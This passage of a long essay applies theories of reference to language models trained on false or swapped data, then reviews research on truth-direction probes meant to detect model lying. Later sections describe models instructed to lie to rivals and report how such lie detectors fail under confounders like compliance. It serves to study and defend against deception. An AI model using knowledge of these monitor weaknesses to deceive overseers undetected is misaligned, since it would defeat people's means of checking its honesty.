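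Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that a model is like a library, which passes on what people wrote without having beliefs of its own. They call reference "basic" when something with beliefs, desires and intentions produces it, and "derivative" when it depends on someone else's earlier reference, as in a photocopied letter. The copying can be accidental, as when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier.

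A model, unlike a photocopier, produces new sentences. To show how these could still have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, but it is about Obama, because the program took both the name and the sentence structure from text that people wrote. Modern models are more complicated, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that they also preserve the intelligibility of their training text, and would produce gibberish if they were trained on it.

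Text can be intelligible without being true, so a model trained on falsehoods about Peano can still produce meaningful sentences about him. On the library view, however, the model would have no false beliefs, just as a library that owns an inaccurate biography of Peano is not itself mistaken about him.

The library view has trouble explaining names a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state true facts about them under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no training text uses it for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

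The reference might instead come from human feedback during training, the designers, the user who wrote the prompt or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising of these, but a reader could make equally good sense of the same words if the wind had drawn them in sand. They find it simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, so on that theory the example is evidence that models have them.

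False data could affect an invented name more than an inherited one. Suppose the corpus had swapped the careers of Robespierre and Danton, and the model chose Danton for its riddle. The riddle would describe Robespierre's career, so a well-informed reader would guess Robespierre, but the model's answer would be Danton. If the reader's interpretation determines what "Marion Starlight" refers to, the false data have changed the reference to Robespierre. If the model's intention determines it, the name refers to Danton, and most of the riddle's description of him is false.

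### A disease that existed only in fake papers

In all these cases, the name referred to a real person, but a fabricated document can also introduce a name that has no bearer. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and described it in preprints (papers posted without peer review). The news report *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* says she chose the name because it "sounded ridiculous". She also invented an author, Izgubljenovic, and the author's employer, Asteria Horizon University. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several chatbots might then have told a user with sore, itchy eyes that bixonimania was the cause. Three researchers in India cited the preprints in a journal article, which the journal retracted after the hoax came out, according to *‘Bixonimania’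 Is a Fake Disease*.

Some of the chatbots may have found the preprints by searching the web rather than through training, but this makes little difference to what the name refers to. The chain of uses goes back to the preprints and stops there. If training preserves reference, as Koch argues, it also preserves a failure to refer. Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* uses the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named, and its consumers, who rely on the producers' information. Grindrod argues that language models are only ever consumers. The name "bixonimania" had no producers, so the researchers who cited the preprints were no better able than the chatbots to refer to anything with it.

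There are at least three ways to understand the name. It could be an empty name, like "Vulcan", which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier gave to a planet that he wrongly thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit. It could be a fictional name, like "Sherlock Holmes". Or it could be a name for the fabrication itself, as it may be in a news report that says bixonimania fooled several chatbots. The choice affects which sentences are true:

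| Sentence | Empty name | Fictional name | Name for the fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bixonimania makes the eyes itch" | not true | true only in the story | false, since a hoax has no symptoms |
| "A researcher made up bixonimania" | not strictly true | true | true |
| "Bixonimania does not exist" | true | true, if it means that there is no such disease | false, since the hoax exists |

In the preprints, the name is closest to a fictional one, because its inventor was pretending, as a novelist does. But the chatbots and the researchers who cited the preprints were not pretending. They used the name as if it stood for a real disease, so in their use it is more like "Vulcan".

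"There is a disease called 'bixonimania'" and "researchers at Asteria Horizon University studied patients" are false on all three readings. A model that accepts them has false beliefs about medicine and about where its information came from, if it has beliefs at all. This holds even on the first column's reading, where nobody can have a false belief about bixonimania itself because there is nothing for the belief to be about. A developer can correct the model by teaching it that there is no such disease. Translating the name would not help, because it does not stand for any other disease.

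On the description theory, "bixonimania" might refer to a real condition. Sore, itchy eyes after too much time at a screen are a real complaint, and if ordinary eye strain fits most of the description in the preprints, the name refers to eye strain and some of the chatbots' answers were true. Kripke rejects this kind of conclusion for unicorns. He argues that even if explorers found animals that matched the stories, that alone would not show that the stories were about those animals. The same seems right for "bixonimania", because its inventor was not describing any condition she had found in patients.

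A fabricated name could later come to refer to something real. If doctors began to use "bixonimania" for a condition they saw in their patients, they would become the name's first producers, and a model trained on their reports could inherit that reference. A model trained on the preprints and the news reports about them would have learned two uses of the name. If someone asked it what causes bixonimania, it could answer "too much screen time", following the preprints, or "a researcher made it up", following the news.

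## When enough errors amount to a change of meaning

Doctors who adopted "bixonimania" for a real condition would know that they were giving the word a new use. But a name's reference can also change when everyone who uses the name means to keep it the same. "Madagascar", or some earlier form of the word, was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo learned the name second-hand and used it for an island, and for a few hundred years European mapmakers drew a large island off East Africa with that name. Europeans reached the real island around 1500, and *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift in the name to the sixteenth century. Bad data contributed to the change. Notes on Marco Polo hosted by Japan's National Institute of Informatics trace the island's name to a miscopied word for Mogadishu in his manuscripts.

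Gareth Evans's *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) used the Madagascar case against a causal theory based on Kripke's picture of names. Polo and his readers meant to follow earlier speakers, so the theory implies that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland and that everyone who calls Madagascar an island is wrong. Evans also imagined a hospital swapping two babies after their mothers had named them. The man everybody has called Jack all his life is surely Jack, even though the woman who raised him gave the name to the other baby.

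### The dominant source

Evans kept the idea that reference needs a causal link, but on his view the link runs from a thing to the information that speakers associate with a name. The name refers to the dominant source of that information, even if the information does not fit the source. Evans compares this with sight. A person sees an object only if it causes their visual impression, and it is not enough for the object to match the impression.

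Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, retells Evans's example of an impostor who takes Napoleon's place. If this happened when Napoleon was an unknown officer, nearly everything we know about "Napoleon" comes from the impostor, so the name refers to the impostor. If it happened just before Waterloo, the name refers to the original man, and we falsely believe he fought there.

Evans identified the dominant source by asking how speakers would react if they learned the facts, not by counting pieces of information. In another of his examples, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the old villagers mistake a hermit for him. Once those villagers have died, the name may come to refer to the hermit. But it still refers to the man who left if the younger villagers care enough about the stories of him that, on learning the truth, they would say the hermit isn't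 Turnip.

Noonan objects that the same reactions would show which descriptions matter most to speakers, so we cannot tell Evans's theory apart from a description theory that includes descriptions such as "the cause of these reports". This seems right about villagers, but a researcher who knows how a training corpus was made can trace each sentence to its source without asking anyone for a reaction.

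Defenders of the causal theory have their own explanations of how "Madagascar" changed its reference. Kripke suggested that a mistaken use can become so habitual in a community that it overrides the older one. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, argues that later events determine whether a misuse was just a mistake or the start of a new name, much as they determined whether Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on one recording began a new style. On both accounts, a community has to take up the new use.

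### Charity

Interpretationists start from everything a speaker says and does. David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man, Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes and what his words mean. One of his constraints is Davidson's principle of charity, which in its simple form favours the interpretation on which Karl's beliefs are mostly true, at least as we see it. An interpretation on which nearly everything he says about "France" is false probably assigns the name to the wrong country.

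Lewis thought this version too crude, because Karl's experience may have misled him. Under a better principle, we also attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. Lewis also thought the meanings of Karl's sentences should follow from reasonably simple and uniform rules, so an interpreter can't invent a special meaning to rescue one awkward sentence.

### Four corpora

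Imagine four versions of a large and otherwise accurate corpus:

- In the one-page corpus, "The capital of France is Berlin" appears on a single page.
- In the Berlin corpus, every page that mentions France's capital gives it as Berlin.
- In the swapped corpus, a program has exchanged names in pairs throughout: "France" with "Japan", "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on. Other words stay the same.
- In the mixed corpus, the program has done this to half the articles.

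The three views agree about the first two and then diverge:

| Corpus | Causal chain | Dominant source | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page | false, about France | false, about France | false, about France |
| Berlin | false, about France | false, about France | false, about France |
| Swapped | "Japan" means Japan, and much of the text is false | "Japan" means France, and the text is true | "Japan" means France, and the text is true |
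| Mixed | "Japan" means Japan, and many sentences in the swapped half are false | neither country dominates | two interpretations tie |

A corpus in which only one page gets the capital of France wrong is an easy case. The page's writer used "France" to refer to France and made a mistake about its capital. A model trained on the corpus would almost always answer "Paris" when asked for the capital.

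The Berlin corpus looks harder, because "Berlin is the capital of France" is so common in it that an interpreter might try to make the sentence true. Taking "France" to mean Germany would do it, but would make many sentences about French rivers, borders and presidents false. Taking "Berlin" to mean Paris would do the same to other sentences about Berlin. The interpreter could also say that "capital" means capital for every country except France, but Lewis excludes special rules of this sort. His improved principle of charity supports reading the sentence as a false claim about France, since anyone who had read only these pages would believe that Berlin was its capital. Repeating the error on every page therefore doesn't change the meaning, because the many true sentences about France keep the name referring to France.

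In the swapped corpus, a program has exchanged the words for France and Japan, so the text describes "Japan" as a republic whose capital is "Tokyo", and "France" as a country with an emperor. (Krestnikov's coherent Wikipedia text is a real corpus of roughly this kind.) France is the dominant source of the information about "Japan", because the people who wrote it were writing about France, and the sentences about "Japan" are true of France. On the causal view, however, "Japan" still refers to Japan, because the program took the word from ordinary English and put it into sentences that are false of Japan. If the people who ran the program intended the result as a code, though, they gave "Japan" a new reference, as Kripke's speaker did when he named an aardvark Napoleon. On Michaelson's account, a community that went on to use "Japan" for France could also change its reference without intending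 to.

### Half the corpus

A simple calculation shows what charity implies between these extremes. Suppose that a share s of the sentences containing "Japan" were originally about France and the rest were about Japan. Suppose also that all the original sentences were true, and that a share t of each group would be true of either country, as "Japan has a coastline" is. Then

- if "Japan" means Japan, the share of true sentences is 1 − s + st;
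- if "Japan" means France, it is s + (1 − s)t.

The difference is (1 − 2s)(1 − t), which is zero for any t when s is one half. If the best interpretation were the one with the most true sentences, "Japan" would mean Japan in a corpus that was 49% swapped and France in one that was 51% swapped. It is hard to believe that such a small change in the data could change the meaning so much.

Evans's theory has a similar problem if dominance is determined by counting. Michaelson objects to such "voting schemes" in general, because someone has to decide how much each vote should weigh. Michael Devitt, another defender of the causal theory, allows a name's reference to be indeterminate for a period before it switches. That seems to describe the mixed corpus better than a switch at exactly one half.

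Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) gives a way to describe such cases. Field's example is the word "mass" as Newtonians used it. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does. Newtonians didn't make this distinction, and nothing about their use of the word favoured one quantity over the other. Field concludes that "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

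For the mixed corpus, this gives:

| Sentence | Meaning Japan | Meaning France | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan has a coastline" | true | true | true |
| "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" | true | true | true |
| "Japan is a republic" | false | true | neither |
| "Japan is a republic with an emperor" | false | false | false |

The sentence about Tokyo is true on both interpretations only if the two names change meaning together, so that "Tokyo" means Paris whenever "Japan" means France. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, explains how names can get their referents together. In his example, a detective introduces "Jack" and "Jill" as names for a pair of murderers by describing what each did and how they were related, and either both names then refer or neither does.

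The sentence "Japan is a republic with an emperor" matters most for a trained model. Neither half of the corpus contains it, but a model that blended the two halves might produce it, and it would be true of neither country. A model could instead use context to keep the halves apart, writing about a president in some documents and an emperor in others. "Japan" would then be ambiguous, like "bat", and would have a definite reference each time the model used it. Partial reference applies only if the model has merged the two countries.

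### Exchanging everything

Charity favoured France in the swapped corpus because words such as "republic" and "emperor" kept their ordinary meanings. Hilary Putnam argued that an interpreter has no right to assume this. His permutation argument starts with any interpretation I, which assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each predicate. Let π be any rule that exchanges things one for one. Then define a new interpretation J:

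J(name) = π(I(name))

J(predicate) = the set of all π(x) for x in I(predicate).

A name's referent under J is in a predicate's set under J exactly when the same holds under I. For example, if π exchanges France and Japan, then under J "France" refers to Japan, and "republic" applies to Japan but not to France, so "France is a republic" is still true. The same method works for relations such as "borders", so every sentence built from these parts has the same truth value under J as under I.

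Charity alone therefore can't show that "Japan" means France in the swapped corpus. The word could mean Japan and just as many sentences would be true, provided the meanings of "republic" and the other predicates changed to match. Charity also can't show that "France" means France in an ordinary corpus. The same sentences are true whichever permutation the interpreter chooses, so structure alone cannot determine reference.

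Putnam went further and used arguments of this kind to conclude that an ideal theory cannot be false. As Lewis reconstructs the argument, the right interpretation is whichever one makes our whole theory of the world true, and the world nearly always contains enough things to supply one. One objection is that words must also have the right causal connections to what they refer to. Putnam answers that this only adds another sentence to the theory, which an interpreter can make true by reinterpreting "causal". Lewis thinks this answer is confused, because the interpretation must itself satisfy the causal condition, not just make a sentence about causes true.

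Lewis's own solution is that some things and classes are more natural than others, and the more natural ones are better candidates for reference. A single object made up of some coffee, a sparrow and a shoe is a poor candidate, though a speaker can still refer to it deliberately. Naturalness comes in degrees, and the best interpretation balances naturalness against truth.

This favours "republic" in the ordinary sense over "republic, except that Japan counts and France does not". It does not directly favour France over Japan, since one country is as natural as the other. Once the predicates have their ordinary meanings, charity can again support reading "Japan" as France in the swapped corpus. Being a republic is not a very natural property by the standards of physics, but it only has to be more natural than the alternative. Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*,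 points out that the solution commits Lewis to classes that are natural or arbitrary in themselves. Anyone who rejects that needs another way to choose, and causal connections are the obvious candidate. However, people who appeal to causes disagree about the swapped corpus, depending on whether they trace the name or the information.

### What images and other languages add

Language models turn words into vectors, and the distances between these vectors form a pattern. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, reviews evidence that these patterns are similar across languages and resemble those in models trained on images. Researchers can sometimes line up the vectors of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words.

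He also replies to the worry that structural matches are too easy to find. The permutation argument lets an interpreter redefine every relation, but a model uses one particular measure of distance, and most ways of pairing up words would not preserve it. This limits which relations count, and so partly fills the role of Lewis's naturalness.

Suppose a researcher aligned a model trained on the swapped English corpus with one trained on ordinary French text. "Japan" would have roughly the same position in the English model as "France" has in the French one, so the alignment would probably pair the two words. A single multilingual model might even use the same internal state for both. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found shared features for the same concept in English, French and Chinese.

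Such a match supports the translation that charity recommends, but it only connects one representation with another, which Søgaard calls "weak" reference, as opposed to reference to the world itself. It doesn't rule out Putnam's permutations, which can change the referents of both languages at once. It also doesn't show which words should count as mistakes. If every name is a single token, training on the swapped corpus could produce the same network as training on the original, with the vectors for "France" and "Japan" exchanged. Without seeing which word went with which vector, a researcher could not tell which corpus the network came from.

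Photographs of Paris are caused partly by Paris itself, so they would give the model a more direct source of information about the city than more text would. If the swapped corpus included pictures of the Eiffel Tower captioned "Tokyo", the case for translating "Tokyo" as Paris would be stronger on Evans's view. If the captions had not been swapped, pictures of Tokyo would be labelled "Tokyo", and the model's situation would be closer to that of a model trained on the mixed corpus.

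Søgaard suggests that different words get their reference in different ways. Internal structure may be enough for colour words, while chains of communication seem more suitable for names. That combination would make "republic" mean republic and "Japan" mean Japan, so the swapped text would be false even if it lined up well with the French.

### Thorough deception

If we interpret people charitably, thorough liars seem to count as truthful. Someone who tells one lie about France says something false, but someone who changes every other sentence to match may end up telling the truth about Japan. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn makes a general version of this objection. He argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, could not even arise, which he finds absurd.

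The objection overstates what consistency can achieve. A propagandist who invents a country's rivers, kings and wars may never contradict himself, but probably no real country fits his story. To make the story true, an interpreter would have to give its words bizarre meanings. Lewis's appeal to naturalness is supposed to rule out such meanings, and *Lewis on magnetism* explains that its purpose is to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true. The swapped corpus is unusual because it is derived from an accurate description of the world.

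Lewis's improved principle of charity also helps. Readers who trust the propagandist have evidence that would have misled anyone, so a charitable interpreter should attribute false beliefs to them. The principle is less decisive for someone who has learned about the world only from the swapped corpus. In that position, we might have come to believe falsehoods about Japan or truths about France under the name "Japan", and the principle doesn't determine which.

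I think the objection succeeds to that extent, because on the charitable view, a reader who only ever encountered the swapped corpus would be mostly right.

The reader of the swapped encyclopedia gets into trouble when they act on what it says. If they fly to Japan to see the Eiffel Tower, they have made a mistake, at least about the country that airlines call "Japan".

A chatbot is never isolated in this way, because its users speak ordinary English. Lewis ties the meaning of a sentence to a convention of truthfulness between a speaker and the people he usually talks to. If a chatbot trained on the swapped corpus tells a traveller "Japan is a republic", the sentence is false in the traveller's language, even if the model's internal state correctly represents France. A program that reversed the swap in every question and answer would fix the problem. Swapping names would not fix a model trained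 on the Berlin corpus, because any swap that corrected its answer about France's capital would make its other answers about France, Paris or Berlin wrong.

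## How a model trained on true and false text comes to separate them

Most real corpora mix true and false sentences about the same countries, people and diseases, with no labels marking which are which. Yet after training on such text, a language model's activations often differ between true and false statements, and fairly simple probes can detect the difference. Researchers hope to use these probes to catch models lying, or to check whether a model has accepted a falsehood they implanted in it. That will work only if the difference in activations depends on whether a statement is true, and not on something that usually accompanies truth.

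### Finding a truth direction

For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", researchers often probe the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each layer then yields 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point h in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average point and fit the formula

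P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, which training adjusts until the probabilities are high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space, which researchers call a truth direction, and true statements lie further along it than false ones.

The early studies date from 2022 and 2023. As Poulis and colleagues recount, Burns and colleagues separated true from false statements without truth labels, while Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, then found linear directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures.

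Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks them backwards. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used AUROC to test whether probes were creating the direction themselves. On one set of statements, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and 1.0 with its trained weights. So training produces the difference that the probes detect, but this result doesn't show whether it is a difference in truth.

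### Why truth might help prediction

Language models are trained only to predict text, yet they can develop a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most writers to go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

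In a corpus that labels each event it mentions as certain, merely possible or certainly false, the certainly false events tended to appear in the same articles. Of the events labelled certain or certainly false, 2.09% were certainly false. If these were scattered independently, the probability that two events from the same article were both certainly false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual rate was 0.0009, about twice as high.

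Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who made the corpus and describe it in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge from the text alone whether an event happened, so the labels do not record whether statements are true. For example, the sentence "The army did not attack" may be true, but the attack it mentions is labelled certainly false. (The articles are the introductions of Wikipedia articles, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *MAVEN*, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news stories.) The figures therefore show that mentions of things that did not happen cluster together, which is not good evidence that false statements do. The hypothesis is still plausible, because people who believe one conspiracy theory often repeat others.

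### The saving from one bit

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each text contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from a set of N attributes.

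Consider a model that has memorised every correct attribute and has to predict the last one in a text. If it ignores the first pair, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/N. When N is large, its average loss is approximately

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/N) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log N.

Now suppose that the model can tell which kind of text it is reading. In a correct text it predicts the last attribute with certainty and has a loss of 0. In a random text it can only guess among N attributes, with a loss of log N. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log N, so knowing the kind of text saves

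H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is when "yes" has probability ρ. With base-2 logarithms, the saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.47 bits at ρ = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

The first pair gives the model nearly all the information it needs to tell true text from random text. If the attribute is wrong, the text must be random. If it is right, the generator could still have picked it by chance, but with 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5, that is the case for only one in 513 correct first pairs.

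### A circuit that cancels

In the simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, a single layer transforms each token and then averages the results over the tokens so far. For a subject, the transformation adds the correct attribute and subtracts the subject. For an attribute, it adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts the attribute.

The pair "France, Paris" therefore contributes +Paris, −France, +France and −Paris, which cancel out if they are equally strong. The pair "France, Rome" contributes +Paris, −France, +Italy and −Rome, which do not cancel out, so the network's internal state is a longer vector after a false pair than after a true one.

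The difference in length between true and false pairs is not yet a truth direction, and a proof shows that no linear probe can separate the pairs at this stage. Normalization, a standard step that divides a state by its length, makes them separable. Besides the four contributions, the state contains the attribute's own vector and a marker for its position in the text. Suppose each of these two has length 1, and each of the four contributions has length ½ after averaging. A true pair then leaves a state of length √2, and a false pair leaves one of length √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3. Dividing by these lengths shrinks the position marker's length to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A probe can now distinguish the two by reading the marker alone, even though the marker has nothing to do with truth.

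Normalization also adjusts the network's confidence. After a true pair, dividing by a smaller length makes the score for "British" stand out more. After "France, Rome, Churchill", the score for "British" is lower and equals the score for "Paris", which nothing has cancelled.

### Memorising first

A network cannot detect that "Rome" is wrong until it has learned that "Paris" is right, so the truth direction should appear late. Ravfogel and colleagues found this when they trained all the parts of a one-layer network with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of training texts, the network had memorised the attributes and predicted the correct one with near certainty, even in random texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident after a false pair. With ρ = 0.999 the direction took longer to appear, and with no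 false texts it never appeared. Small transformers trained on English sentences, paired so that both were true or both false, also memorised the attributes first and developed a truth direction later.

Tests on models trained on ordinary text support parts of this account. Llama-3-8B gave the correct last word of a factual sentence about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. After false sentences, shifting the model's activations in the direction from their average on false statements to their average on true ones tended to raise that probability, so this direction affects what the model predicts.

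The two phases were much less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Between steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of test facts it could complete rose from 24% to 82%, while the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.80. In this model, the separation emerged gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization created it. So large models may track truthfulness for the same reason, but probably by a different mechanism.

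### Truthful personas

In the artificial language, the only clue that a text is accurate is that its first attribute is correct. Ordinary text contains many other clues. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, had already proposed that sources that tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. On their account, a model groups such sources into a "persona", infers from the context which persona the text comes from, and continues it accordingly.

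They tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, with questions from TruthfulQA. A probe given only the activations for the question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. They then trained the model on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of answers that human raters judged truthful rose from 32% to 58%, while training on false answers lowered it to 7%. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

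Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to be true. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The networks then extended a truthful agent's behaviour to an operator missing from that agent's training examples. When each of the main agents was truthful about a different mix of operators, the networks no longer did this consistently. In the first version, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever agent was writing, so the network apparently computed both and output the one that fitted the agent.

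However, the researchers picked the true meanings at random, so the labels "true" and "false" would fit the equations equally well if swapped. The networks learned which agents behave alike, and only the researchers' labels made one group truthful.

### Truth, frequency or reliability

A truth direction could represent whether a statement is true, whether it gives the most frequent answer in the training data, or whether a reliable speaker would make it. In the artificial language, these coincide by design, because a subject's correct attribute is also its most frequent one and the one that every accurate text gives.

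Other data could pull them apart. Imagine a corpus with 200 careful documents and 800 careless ones, all of which say which country various cities are in. The careful documents are right about nearly every city and the careless ones make random errors, so the right answer is usually also the most frequent. There are three exceptions:

- For city A, the careful documents are right and the careless ones all make the same mistake.
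- For city B, the careful documents all make the same mistake and the careless ones are right.
- For city C, the careful documents all make the same mistake, and so do all but ten of the careless ones. Those ten are right.

A researcher trains a probe on the ordinary cities and then applies it to the true statement about each exception. The probe's verdict depends on what the direction represents:

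| The direction represents | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | true | true | true |
| the most frequent answer | false | true | false |
| what a reliable speaker would say | true | false | false |

The argument about prediction supports the last row. Because the mistake about city B appears only in careful documents, a model should predict accurate statements after it, and it should predict errors after the true statement, which appears only in careless documents. The model would therefore predict the text better if it grouped the mistake with true statements. If a state's content depends on what training selected it for, this is a good reason to say that the direction represents reliability.

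The cancelling circuit instead suggests the middle row, since it compares each statement with the answer the network has memorised, which is presumably the most frequent one. A larger network might learn that giving the frequent answer about city A is a sign of a careless source.

Training could probably produce the first row only if the corpus contained other evidence about city C, such as its distance from places whose location the model had learned correctly. Krestnikov, who trained models on contradictory corpora, likewise says that the training objective does not inherently favor truth.

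Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran a test somewhat like the one for city A, using prompts instead of probes. They showed models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Performance rose and fell sharply during training, so whether a model goes by what is true or by what sounds true may depend on when its developers stop training it.

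### Probes with shortcuts of their own

Even if a model has a direction for truth, a probe may find a different one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied models playing a game that requires them to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore be detecting either one, much as a classifier trained without pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds could be detecting the bird or the background.

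In a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, such a probe scored 0.006 on the conversations with rivals. One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there. (The prompt states the bit, so this probe may simply have found a copy of it.)

The early truth probes had a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements, according to Poulis and colleagues, who reproduced this kind of failure with their own probes. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on sentences with "not". A probe would fail this way if it had learned that "Paris" and "France" go together, since both words also appear in the false sentence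 "The city of Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

Other limits remained in the later layers. A probe trained on sentences about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

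von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes from earlier studies on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. They built test sets in which truth ran against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
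- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them.

In a further test, the model played a character such as a flat-earther, and the probe had to distinguish true from false answers given under that same instruction. The AUROCs for three of the earlier probes and a new one were:

| Training data for the probe | Flat-earther and similar roles | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
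|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on compliance, and the exception scored 0 on persona belief. The new probe, in the last row, did well because its training data included cases where the model had to answer falsely to follow its instructions, so compliance no longer correlated with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues expect other such confounders to exist, and these could still distort the new probe's results.

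### One direction or several

These failures may occur because models have no general truth direction, or only because probes trained on narrow data miss it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and narrower truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, when detecting whether the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on all of these tests.

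It is less clear that this general direction represents truth. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in these data, though it is true only in a story. Another dataset contains instructions to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count the model's true statements there as lies. A direction that fits all these labels must represent something broader than truth, perhaps whether a statement is appropriate in its context. Shifting activations along the general direction also made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas shifting them along the narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers. Ravfogel and colleagues' successful intervention on Llama-3-8B fits this pattern, because their direction came from statements about a single relation, which languages people speak.

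None of these probe experiments tests a case like city C. von Klinski and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly, because they wanted to know whether a probe can recover what a model would say when it has no reason to lie. On those questions, a probe for truth and a probe for the model's usual answer would get the same score. The scores would differ for a model that had learned from its whole corpus that Berlin is the capital of France.

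## Which errors training filters out and which it keeps

A model is unlikely to learn that Paris is the capital of France if every page in its corpus gives Berlin as the capital. Most corpora contain the right answer alongside wrong ones, and some kinds of error affect the trained model much more than others. Researchers first studied these differences using mislabelled photographs.

### Memorising noise and ignoring it

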